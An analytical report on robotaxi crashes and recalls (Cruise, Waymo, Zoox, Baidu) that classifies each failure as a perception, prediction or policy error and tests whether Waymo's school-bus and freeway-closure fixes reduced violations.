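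In the bus and pickup crashes, the robotaxis' software gave more weight to a general expectation than to direct evidence of how the vehicle in front was moving. Training can encourage this because, as *AMD* (2025) points out, driving data contains many examples of common behaviour and few of rare behaviour. A similar shortage of examples can cause a detector to miss rare objects.

Rao and colleagues measured how uneven the errors can be. Their model makes five forecasts for each vehicle, and the error is the distance between where the best forecast ended and the vehicle's true position. The average error was 2.34 metres over all samples and 14.72 metres over the worst 1%. The worst 1% is bound to be worse than average, but training the model on half the data gave stronger evidence of unevenness. The overall error rose by 9%, while the error on the worst 1% rose by 31%. Removing a component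 designed to counter the bias towards common patterns also raised the error on the worst 1%, by 30.5%.

Their model also predicted that a car on a two-way road would drive forward, but the car unexpectedly reversed. In another scene, it detected that a car stood at an odd angle and predicted that the driver would reverse into a parking space, but the driver moved forward to adjust position. Detecting an unusual situation therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *SAIL* (2026) describes a model that predicted continued forward motion for a vehicle that stopped at a stop line, an error much like the one Cruise's system made about the bus. These are research models tested on public datasets, so they support the general mechanism but can't establish what happened inside any robotaxi.

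### The case for isolated bugs

The companies described the crashes as rare events with specific causes, and this explanation is persuasive for Cruise's collision with a bus. A single software release introduced the problem, and Cruise fixed it within two days of the crash. In Cruise's simulations, similar collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. Cruise also noted that its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another such crash. This is weaker evidence because those miles cover the company's whole driverless record, and the faulty release had been in use for only ten weeks.

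A rare crash can still come from a learned blind spot, because a system may fail almost every time in a situation it almost never meets. Cruise described its 2022 crash as the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, but very few of those turns can have involved a speeding car in a right-turn lane. Cruise didn't report how often the system failed in those few turns, which is the rate needed to judge whether it had a blind spot.

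The crashes with the towed pickup are harder to explain as an isolated bug. Two Waymo cars hit it on different streets and at different speeds, so random error is an unlikely explanation. The affected software also dated back to March 2022, so the problem wasn't limited to one recent release. However, both crashes involved the same pickup, and crash reports wouldn't show how many Waymo cars had passed other badly towed vehicles without hitting them.

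Zoox had already cited rarity after two crashes in April 2024, in which its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard and motorcycles hit them from behind. In one of the crashes, the software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision". According to a chronology published by NHTSA, Zoox argued that there was no defect because such events were unlikely and of low severity. It filed a recall in March 2025 in light of the agency's position, about a month before the Las Vegas crash. The manoeuvres differed from the one in Las Vegas, so the earlier crashes are only weak evidence of a wider problem with Zoox's predictions.

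The bus crash looks most like an ordinary software bug. The pickup crashes probably came from a general assumption about how vehicles move, which engineers could have written into the software or the system could have learned. The Zoox crash is the most plausible learned blind spot of the three, because a predictor's confidence usually comes from training, though the public evidence is a single crash. All three companies had begun installing their fixes within nine days. Fixes that quick might have been small changes to hand-written code, but they could also have been rules added on top of a learned model without retraining it.

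## Situations the vehicle recognised and handled badly

Few public records contain enough evidence to call a failure a policy error. Waymo's flood recall is the clearest exception, because the company stated that the car had detected the water.

### The flood in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The chronology in the recall report stops there. According to Traffic Technology Today, the water swept the car into Salado Creek, and recovering it from downstream took four days.

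The report describes the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to "slow but not stop in response to detecting" a flooded lane that may be impassable. It therefore states both the detection and the response, but the reason for the response is unknown because Waymo left the cause field empty.

The failure to stop seems to have been a fault in the driving policy rather than in perception, even though the car didn't know how deep the water was. A policy has to work with the information that sensors can provide, and the possibility that the water was too deep to cross was enough to justify stopping. People can't judge the depth of brown water from its surface either, which is why the US National Weather Service tells drivers to turn around. The report doesn't give the distance at which the water was detected, and if the car had only a second to react, slowing down may have been all it could do.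 This is unlikely, because Waymo describes slowing without stopping as the system's general behaviour on such roads.

The recall report's chronology also starts after an incident on April 4, when another empty Waymo car got stuck in high water elsewhere in San Antonio and had to be pulled out. If that car also detected the water and drove on, the case for a repeated failure becomes much stronger. If it was on a slow street, the defect may not be confined to faster roads. The report doesn't mention the incident, so neither point can be settled.

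According to the chronology, after the April 20 event Waymo introduced "additional" restrictions on driving where floods were likely. This implies that it already had some restrictions, which had failed to keep this car out of the water.

The interim remedy only keeps cars away from likely floods, so a burst water main on a dry day would presumably still cause the same behaviour. Waymo's other measures were restrictions of the same type. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reported that the company changed its operations in intense rain and limited access to areas prone to flash floods.

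NHTSA's report still lists the final remedy as under development. A remedy that makes the car stop for such water would confirm an error in the driving policy, while one that improves the car's estimate of depth would suggest that Waymo also found its perception inadequate.

### Objectives that pull against each other

A robotaxi has to make progress, avoid blocking other people, keep clear of hazards and obey traffic law, and it often can't do all four at once. A planner can handle this by giving each possible path a total cost,

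J = w₁ × delay + w₂ × obstruction + w₃ × danger + w₄ × rule-breaking,

and choosing the path with the lowest J. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each objective counts. In a learned system they may not exist as separate numbers, but training still has to settle the same trade-offs. Weights that work well in ordinary traffic can give a terrible answer somewhere unusual, even if every sensor works and every forecast is sound.

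The flood recall's limitation to faster roads fits this explanation. Let q be the probability that the water is too deep, F the cost of driving into deep water and S the cost of stopping in the road. Stopping is the better choice when qF is greater than S, or q > S/F. Say that F is 1,000. On a quiet street S might be 10, so the car should stop if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the water is too deep. On a 40 mph road, where a stopped car could be hit from behind, S might be 100, and the threshold rises to 10%. A car that puts the chance at 5% would stop on the street and drive on along the faster road. (All of these numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't published how its system makes the decision.)

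The arithmetic in that example is correct. Any error would be in the values, for instance if F were set for a stalled car when the real risk was a car in a creek. Slowing down is the right compromise in shallow water, where the main danger is losing grip, but it makes little difference in water deep enough to carry the car away.

Training on human driving could produce the same behaviour without anyone setting a weight. Most water on roads is shallow, and most drivers slow down and go through it, so the training data would contain thousands of examples of slowing and very few of turning back. The flood would then be a learned blind spot. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a badly chosen weight, but nothing in the public record favours either one.

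Engineers can't fix such errors just by making a car more cautious. A car that stops for every large puddle will block traffic, and one that brakes hard whenever it is uncertain will get hit from behind, as Zoox's test vehicles did in 2024. Too little caution can also cause crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi company that works with Uber, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas. According to The Next Web, the agency described the problem as "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability". Excessive assertiveness is a policy error, but "insufficient capability" could refer to almost any kind of failure.

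### A police officer's hand signals

On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall concerning intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. A collision prompted the recall. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

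According to NHTSA's notice, as reported in 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news item, Waymo cars that had stopped for an officer's hand signals might not stay stopped and could enter the intersection without permission.

The first stop shows that the system could recognise the gesture and knew what it meant. A simple failure to understand hand signals is therefore a poor explanation, although headlines about the recall could easily give that impression. The failure came afterwards, and there are two main possibilities:

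- The system dropped the officer from its description of the scene once it could no longer detect them. That would be a perception gap, similar to the way Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's tracking history.
- The system still had the instruction on record but treated the officer's absence as permission to go. That would be a policy error.

Which of these happened is unknown. The second seems slightly more likely, because the notice describes a failure to remain stationary and Waymo said the fix helps its cars respond better to manual commands. But a car that loses track of an officer also responds badly, so the wording is weak evidence.

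Either way, the car needed to retain an instruction for a few seconds. A bus 12 metres long, crossing at 5 metres per second, hides a stationary officer for about 2.4 seconds. A careful driver would wait for the bus to pass and look again. But the instruction can't stay in force forever, because a car that keeps waiting after the officer has left will block the intersection. Any rule about how long to wait therefore trades the risk of moving too soon against the risk of blocking traffic. If Waymo's system stopped waiting too soon, it may have been designed to avoid blocking traffic, though no public document confirms this.

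Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* treats the recall as a sign that driving is a social activity, full of improvised arrangements that software has to learn one at a time. This argument better fits another event that month, when a Waymo car on a California freeway tried to pass a police car that was weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back. Rivers reports that the robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder. It had presumably detected the police car, since it was steering around it, but it treated the car as a slow vehicle to overtake. No rule of the road explains what such weaving means. The argument fits the recall less well because losing sight of an officer behind a vehicle is a much more ordinary problem, and a car can keep waiting without any social insight.

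Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update on November 6, while the Chinese item says the recall covers software older than a September 17 update. The most likely explanation for the different dates is that the corrected version dates from September and reached the last of the 4,488 cars in November. If so, some cars kept the defect for up to seven weeks after a fix existed. By contrast, Waymo's new software for the wooden pole problem reached all 672 affected cars within a week.

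### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Staying stopped can also be a policy error. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street and stayed there.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote agents to confirm that it was safe to go, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that the agents fell behind. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

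The effect of a queue like this can be sudden. Suppose the agents can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 20. Nobody waits long. If the power cut raises the number to 90, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes it holds 300 requests, and a car that asks then will wait five minutes for an answer. None of the cars has changed its behaviour. (The figures are illustrative. Waymo hasn't published its agents' capacity.)

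Requesting help is a sensible policy when one car can't interpret a situation, but a bad one when hundreds of cars can't interpret the same situation at once. Tests of single cars would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because each car behaves as its designers intended.

Dividing the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. Some cars may have stopped because of the traffic around them, and a car could stop more than once.

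The power cut is also weak evidence of a learned blind spot. Waymo described the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment, which sounds like a rule people wrote. Its planned fix was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The information would help perception, but proceeding more decisively is a change of policy.

A similar scene in Wuhan, China, may have had a different cause. In April 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in traffic there, which The Next Web attributes to a system malfunction. If that is right, the Wuhan cars had broken down, while the San Francisco cars were working as designed and waiting for an answer, though both would have looked the same to a passer-by.

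### Zoox and the centre line

In December 2025, Zoox recalled the software on 332 vehicles because they could cross the centre line near intersections or stop in front of oncoming traffic. The company had noticed the problem on August 26, when one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn, went partly into the opposite lane and stopped there. It then searched its driving data and found 62 such events up to December 5, or about four a week. None caused a crash.

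This is far better evidence of a pattern than the single crash that led to Zoox's recall, in which the car had stopped to give way. These events don't appear in the federal crash data, so outsiders could hardly have counted them.

Zoox said that human drivers often make such manoeuvres near intersections, but that the manoeuvres fell short of its own standards. It didn't claim that its cars had failed to detect the centre line. The line is a fixed marking that should be on the vehicle's map, so it would be surprising if perception had missed it in so many places. The cars more likely made a poor trade-off between staying in lane and completing the turn, but the step that failed should still be graded "unknown".

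Zoox's remark also suggests how training might have contributed. A system that learns from human drivers will copy their habits, including the bad ones that usually do no harm. If that happened here, the training data covered these turns thoroughly but showed drivers making them badly, and more data of the same kind would have strengthened the habit.

### Reading the wording of a recall

Companies seldom admit to a bad trade-off, but the verbs in a recall report often suggest which part of the system failed. "Detect", "recognise" and "classify" point to perception, "anticipate" and "predict" to prediction, and "prioritise" and "proceed" to policy. "Respond" is the least helpful, because a car also fails to respond to a hazard it never detected.

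Some phrases also show which objective took priority. The last column of the table is an inference, except in the freeway row, where Waymo gave it as one of two possible explanations.

| Recall | Telling phrase | Objective that won, and what gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Flood, 2026 | "slow but not stop" | Moving along a fast road, over staying out of deep water |
| School buses, 2025 | "avoid impeding progress of priority vehicles" | Keeping out of others' way, over waiting for the bus |
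| Freeway construction, 2026 | "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" | Avoiding one hazard, over staying out of a closed lane |

In the school bus and freeway recalls, the goals that took priority, letting an ambulance through and steering clear of debris, were themselves about safety or courtesy. A reader who looks only for recklessness will miss errors like these.

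A remedy that changes the car's priorities also points to a policy error. But companies describe their errors and remedies with lawyers and customers in mind. It is more comfortable for a company to admit that its car was trying not to block an ambulance than that it didn't notice a bus, so a policy explanation that flatters the company deserves some suspicion unless other evidence supports it.

### The child in Santa Monica

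The January 2026 collision in Santa Monica is harder to classify than any of these. The car could not have detected the child until she was almost in front of it, so whether it handled the situation badly depends on whether it was already going too fast.

The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. At about 8:30 a.m. it turned left onto 24th Street and headed north, past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the robotaxi, went towards the front of the vehicle and ran across the road through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The NTSB puts the robotaxi's speed at 17 mph when it braked. Its front right headlight area hit the girl, who had come from its left and was nearly past it. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

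The early accounts differ on the setting. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), written within days, describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB's later version, based on video, describes a line of cars waiting at a stop sign. The later version is probably more accurate, and it implies the robotaxi had more warning, because one would expect children to get out of cars queued beside a school at that hour.

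Waymo argued that its car had done better than a person would have. It said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company modelled a fully attentive human driver, who would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

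Critics, including the safety engineer Philip Koopman, replied that a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. The comparison assumes a human driver who starts at the robotaxi's own speed, so it measures only how quickly each one brakes. It is good evidence that perception and braking worked well, but it doesn't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed.

Waymo's own figures allow a rough test of the critics' point. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* has a speed *u* after distance *x*, where u² = v² − 2ax. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduced the square of the speed by 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at up to √253, or about 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped without touching her, assuming that she came into view the same distance ahead. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 mph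 adds less than two seconds per 100 metres.

Fifteen miles per hour is also the limit in the school zone next to the crash site. *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* (Santa Monica Daily Press) reports that the collision happened about 40 feet beyond the zone, where the posted limit is 25 mph. The car was therefore 8 mph under the limit, which is the strongest point in Waymo's favour. But California law also requires drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even below the posted limit, and children are no less likely to run into the road 40 feet outside a school zone than inside it.

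This criticism relies partly on hindsight. The 15.9 mph threshold applies to one child at one distance, and a child who ran out closer to the car could be hit at 10 mph. No speed above a crawl removes the risk completely. Still, the critics have the better argument about what a careful driver would do, because slowing down adds only a few seconds and a hidden child is much more likely there than on an ordinary street. This judgement about the speed doesn't establish why the system drove at that speed.

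The record doesn't show whether the car was travelling at 17 mph because of the school. It had turned from a stop sign a short distance back, so it may still have been accelerating to 25 mph. Its speed inside the school zone, which it had left seconds earlier, isn't public either. A steady 17 mph would have broken the zone's 15 mph limit, but if the car was accelerating gently, at 1 metre per second squared, it would have left the zone at about 14 mph, within the limit.

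The car's planned speed for the next few seconds would settle much of this. If it planned to level off at 17 mph, its policy had allowed for the school, but not enough. If it planned to keep accelerating to 25 mph, the queue of cars and the time of day had little or no influence on its speed. The cause could then be a policy that ignored the risk, or a prediction system that never considered people it couldn't detect. NHTSA has said that it will examine the system's "intended behavior" around schools, so it should be able to obtain the plan. Its investigation and the NTSB's were still open in late November 2026.

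## Checking whether a fix worked: school buses and closed freeway lanes

Most recall reports end with a software update that the company says corrects the defect. Outsiders can seldom check that claim, because many of the failures are so rare that a year without another one would prove little. Two of Waymo's failures, passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes, happened often enough before and after a dated fix to allow a comparison.

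### How to run the check

A good definition of the failure describes what a witness could observe, such as "passes a school bus while its stop arm is out." If the definition includes a cause, as in "passes a school bus because it wrongly judges that it is in the way," only the company can decide which events fit. It can then leave out any later pass that had another cause, even though a child crossing the road would be in the same danger.

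The next step is to establish when the fix was rolled out. Waymo's updates take a week or two to reach the whole fleet, so each one has a start date and an end date. An event between those dates may involve the old software or the new. Unless the car's software version is public, the event should be left out of both the before and after counts.

The comparison also needs a measure of exposure, meaning the number of chances the cars had to fail. If n₁ events happened over exposure e₁ before the remedy, and n₂ over e₂ after it, the ratio of the two rates is

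R = (n₂ / e₂) ÷ (n₁ / e₁).

R is 1 if the remedy made no difference and 0 if the failures stopped. The ideal exposure is the number of stopped school buses or closed freeway lanes the cars met. Waymo publishes neither, so outsiders have to use miles, fleet size or weeks of school instead. These substitutes can mislead when a company keeps its cars away from a hazard, because the cars then fail less often per mile without getting any better at handling the hazard.

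The last step is to check whether the later events share the original cause. If they do, the remedy failed; otherwise, it may have worked as its engineers intended, and the company overlooked other causes of failure.

### The update behind the school bus recall

Waymo's cars have long had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, the company released software that changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. According to the recall report that NHTSA published as 25E084, a car waiting for a school bus could now determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to get out of the way.

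This combines a prediction error with a policy error. The system misjudged what the other vehicle was trying to do, then prioritised clearing its path over the legal duty to wait. Both steps can be graded "stated". Waymo reported that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so it is a regression. Reviewers could also have had trouble finding it by checking either part alone, since the courtesy features had apparently caused no such trouble with the older predictions.

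On September 22, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went on while the stop arm was still out. This was the first event that Waymo later linked to the defect. The company found it through its own monitoring and received no citation for it. In October, its engineers looked into "increased rates" of such passes and identified the behaviour. On October 30, Waymo decided on a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule, and rolled it out between November 5 and 17. It linked the defect to 12 citations, dated September 25 to November 14, and to no collisions.

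The word "increased" implies that cars were already passing stopped buses before the August release, or at least that some passes had other causes. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency considered earlier incidents highly likely.

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asked whether this was old behaviour that Waymo had missed or new behaviour that its validation had not caught. The recall report suggests it was partly both. Koopman rightly adds that if a release can change how cars treat school buses, millions of safe miles on earlier software are weak evidence about the current version.

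### Austin's count

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted more violations than Waymo did. On November 20, Austin ISD (2025) reported 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week. Even if all 12 of Waymo's citations came from Austin, the recall report's total leaves out at least seven of the district's violations. Some may have happened before the August release reached the cars or after November 14, and others may have had a different cause. The recall report covers only events that Waymo attributed to one behaviour, so its total isn't a count of all illegal passes.

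Five of the 19 incidents came after Waymo assured the district in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. The district took this as proof that the updates weren't working. Both the assurance and the district's conclusion were premature, because the hotfix only began to reach cars on the day of the letter, and some of the cars in those five incidents may still have had the old software.

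The district also asked Waymo to stop driving between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m. until it had a better fix. Waymo declined because it considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The date to use in a before-and-after comparison is November 17, because all 3,067 recalled robotaxis had received the hotfix by then, two weeks before Waymo decided on the December recall. The recall itself changed nothing on the road, although Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that it had taken the cars out of service. Koopman counted "two failed fixes". If he meant the November update and the December recall, they were the same software, so the later violations count against only one fix.

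In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Using different buses suggests that Waymo wanted to check, or collect data on, how well its cars recognised school buses and their signals. That would be an odd use of the session if the only problem had been the cars' priorities. However, nothing public shows what Waymo learned, or whether it had changed any software before the next violations.

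Hafezizadeh also said that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all. The defect in the recall report covers only vehicles that were "stopped or stopping" for the bus, so it includes a car that stops and then goes but not one that never slows down.

By mid-January 2026 the district's total had reached 24. (Some news reports from November 2026 still give the older figure of 19.) The five additional violations came over eight weeks, about five of which were school weeks because of Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. The old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight in that time. If violations occur at random, an unchanged rate would still produce five or fewer about 24% of the time. The Austin figures rule out a complete fix but can't show whether the hotfix reduced the rate. They also depend on when the district found each violation,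 which may have been some time after it happened.

### A wrong answer from a remote agent

The best-documented pass after the hotfix happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. According to the NTSB, a school bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The morning was clear and dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

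Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. The driver behind it followed, bringing the total to six vehicles that illegally passed the bus.

The car's first decision was right, and better than what the human drivers around it did. The hotfix was for cars that move off to avoid blocking someone, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this car moved for that reason. It moved because a person had told it that the signals weren't active, so even a perfect hotfix probably wouldn't have prevented this pass.

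The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. The video may have been poor or the view too narrow. The agent may also have misread the question, or taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. These are all guesses, so the wrong answer is labeled "stated" as a step in the failure, and the reason for it is labeled "unknown".

The car's question may point to a learned blind spot, although the agent's mistake is not one. Flashing red lights should be easy to recognise in clear daylight, so a car that needs help with them may have a weakness in perception. Alternatively, Waymo may have made its cars ask about every school bus as a precaution, in which case the car might have waited correctly without an answer.

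Remote assistance makes a system safer only if the people answering are more reliable than the software on the questions they get. If they gave a wrong answer at one in 10,000 of the stops that Waymo's cars make for remote help in California (an invented rate), there would be about 16 wrong answers a quarter. Most would be harmless, such as one that makes a car wait a minute or so for a school bus it could have passed, but the opposite mistake would send the car past children.

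A company could therefore require a second agent to confirm every "no". Both agents would watch the same video, so their errors wouldn't be independent. If each agent is wrong once in 1,000 times, both would be wrong more often than the once in a million expected from independent errors. A safer rule would keep the car stopped whenever its sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent replies. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has described any change that Waymo made to this procedure.

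### One behaviour, several causes

The event that started NHTSA's investigation may have had yet another cause. On September 22, 2025, in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, steered around the front of the bus near children getting off, and drove away along the bus's left side.

A school bus's red lights face forwards and backwards, and its stop arm swings out from the left, so a car approaching the right side at a right angle may have had no view of either. That could explain why the car set off, but not why it continued, since the lights and stop arm should have come into view as it rounded the front. The behaviour in the recall report would also fit, because the car stopped first and most of the fleet already had the August software. Waymo's first known event has the same date but may be a separate event, because the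 car in Waymo's chronology slowed to 5 mph and the company found the event through monitoring rather than from the news.

| Event | What led the car to pass | Confidence grade | Would the hotfix prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's 12 citations, autumn 2025 | It judged that it was blocking a priority vehicle | Stated | Yes, if it works as described |
| Atlanta, September 22, 2025 | Hidden signals, or the same wrong priority | Unknown | Only if the cause was the wrong priority |
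| Austin, January 12, 2026 | A remote agent gave a wrong answer | Stated | Probably not |

To a bystander, all three would look like a robotaxi ignoring a stop arm. The remedy in the recall report stops the ADS from prioritizing courtesy over staying stopped for a bus "with its red lights flashing and/or the stop arm extended". This rule can help only when the car detects that the signals are on. Waymo also reported "other enhancements" around school buses in the same update. It didn't describe them, but they may have addressed recognition.

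### NHTSA's recall query

On November 6, 2026, almost a year after the hotfix, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said the remedy had reached every affected car. The query replaces the investigation NHTSA opened in 2025 and will also examine what caused the later incidents.

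Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's statement and NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it counted came after the fix can both be true.

"Most" refers to a share of incidents, not a rate. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the hotfix was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between then and the opening of the query. NHTSA's total isn't public, but if there were 25 incidents before the hotfix and 35 spread evenly over the weeks after it, the rate would have fallen from 2.8 a week to 1 a week, making R about 0.36. The hotfix would then have prevented almost two thirds of the incidents expected at the old rate, even though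 most of the incidents that did happen came after it.

But if all 35 incidents happened before March, they fell within about 12 school weeks. The later rate would then be 2.9 a week, and the hotfix would have achieved nothing. The improvement would need another explanation, such as a second update in the spring. NHTSA presumably has the dates of the incidents after November 2025, which would show which case is correct.

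Waymo's own claim is stronger evidence than it may appear. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and early November. If violations occur at random at a rate of λ a week, the chance of none in 20 weeks is e^(−20λ), which is below 5% when λ is above 0.15. Twenty school weeks without a citation would therefore suggest a rate of at most 0.15 a week, a tenth of Austin's earlier 1.5.

The calculation assumes that the cars kept meeting stopped buses as often as before, and that the buses' cameras kept catching illegal passes. Waymo could have routed its cars around school buses, which Koopman suggested as a stopgap, though there is no public sign that it did. Citations also miss some events, including the first one in Waymo's recall chronology. NHTSA has been looking for incidents of every kind, including through a December 3 information request to Waymo (NHTSA, 2025), so its count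 may include passes that no police officer or camera recorded.

The November hotfix had not solved the problem as of mid-January 2026. The available evidence for the period since March favours Waymo, but it comes from the company and NHTSA hasn't confirmed it. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, according to The Robot Report. Safety figures like this don't show whether the cars still pass school buses illegally, because hardly any of these passes injure anyone.

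### Closed freeway lanes in the spring

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them in California without paying passengers, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). NHTSA recall report 26E035 lists 13 events from the following spring. In Phoenix, one car missed ramp-closure signs on April 11 and five more did on April 19. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones on May 18. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries.

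Waymo's explanation was misplaced priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone. That ambiguity matters more for checking the fix than it did for classifying the failure. If Waymo didn't know which of the two caused the failure at the cones, it couldn't know which half of its fix had to work.

The chronology includes an earlier attempt at a fix. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better "awareness and response" to closures. The Bay Area events came about four weeks later. If those measures relied on advance notice of planned closures, they may not have applied to the Bay Area cones, since the recall report doesn't describe that closure as planned.

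Waymo then restricted freeway driving again and wrote new software. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall in June, it expected an update that would detect when a car was in a construction zone and keep cars from entering one. Waymo began installing the update on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the installation on June 29. Waymo also gave remote agents more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. That could get a car out sooner, but it relies on the same kind of human judgement that failed at the Austin school bus five months earlier.

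A ride in May might explain why the update also changed how cars respond to emergency vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a robotaxi carrying a San Francisco couple sped through a freeway construction zone while police chased it. The car may have been one of the seven in the Bay Area, or the incident may have been one of the "other events" that Waymo mentioned but didn't describe.

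### Closed freeway lanes in the autumn

Wilkins, citing the newer recall report, 26E086, reported that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On November 9, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. As before, none of the eleven incidents in those 40 days involved a collision or injury.

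| Waymo's change | Date | Next reported events |
|---|---|---|
| Operational measures for freeway closures | After April 20 | Seven cars on May 18 |
| Software update for construction zones | June 16 to 29 | Eight events from October 1 to November 6 |
| Update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | November 6 | Three cars on November 9 |
| End of driverless freeway driving | From November 11 | None possible while it lasts |

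The recall report dates an incursion by three cars on US Route 101 to November 9, but Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates it to November 5. If the earlier date is right, the incursion happened before the update, and the update had no known failures unless three other cars were involved in a separate incursion on November 9. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places the incursion near Burlingame in the previous week. This agrees with the recall report, so November 9 is more likely to be right.

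Even so, the three cars may not have had the new software yet. Waymo's school bus update took 12 days to reach the fleet and its June freeway update took 13, but the November 9 events came only three days after the November 6 update. The events are therefore weak evidence against that update, but much better evidence against the June remedy, which every car in the June recall had received more than four months earlier.

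On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways with immediate effect, under both the deployment and the driverless-testing permits, as *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported. The department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and, according to KQED, noted that these came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. In effect, the department ran the same check, comparing behaviour before and after a remedy, and decided that the remedy had failed.

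The attempt to overtake a police car that was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco also contributed to the order. This event belongs in a wider category of failures to obey temporary traffic control, rather than in a count of lane closures, because no lane was closed for construction. The same category includes the failure to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals, for which Waymo issued a recall on the same day as its recall over closed lanes.

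Waymo had to halt freeway trips in the state for the second time in 2026, Potter reported. The company filed recall 26E086 on November 19. It was still developing a remedy as of November 30, according to Rivers.

### Why the lane incursions came back

The June remedy might have been too narrow, but that can't explain the three events on November 9. The remedy dealt with construction zones, while the November recall concerns closed lanes, including those that police close after a crash. According to Claims Journal, Waymo described the defect as "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. If most of the eight earlier autumn events involved other kinds of closures, the June update may have worked as designed for construction zones. But the three cars on November 9 drove into lanes that cones had closed for construction, almost exactly as the Bay Area cars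 did in May.

Fleet growth is another possibility, since more cars on more freeways will encounter more closures. The November recall covered 16% more cars than the June one. The increase in freeway driving is unknown, partly because the November count includes Waymo's sixth-generation cars and the June count doesn't. Waymo also doesn't separate freeway miles from city miles in its total, which TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* put at more than 170 million in June 2026.

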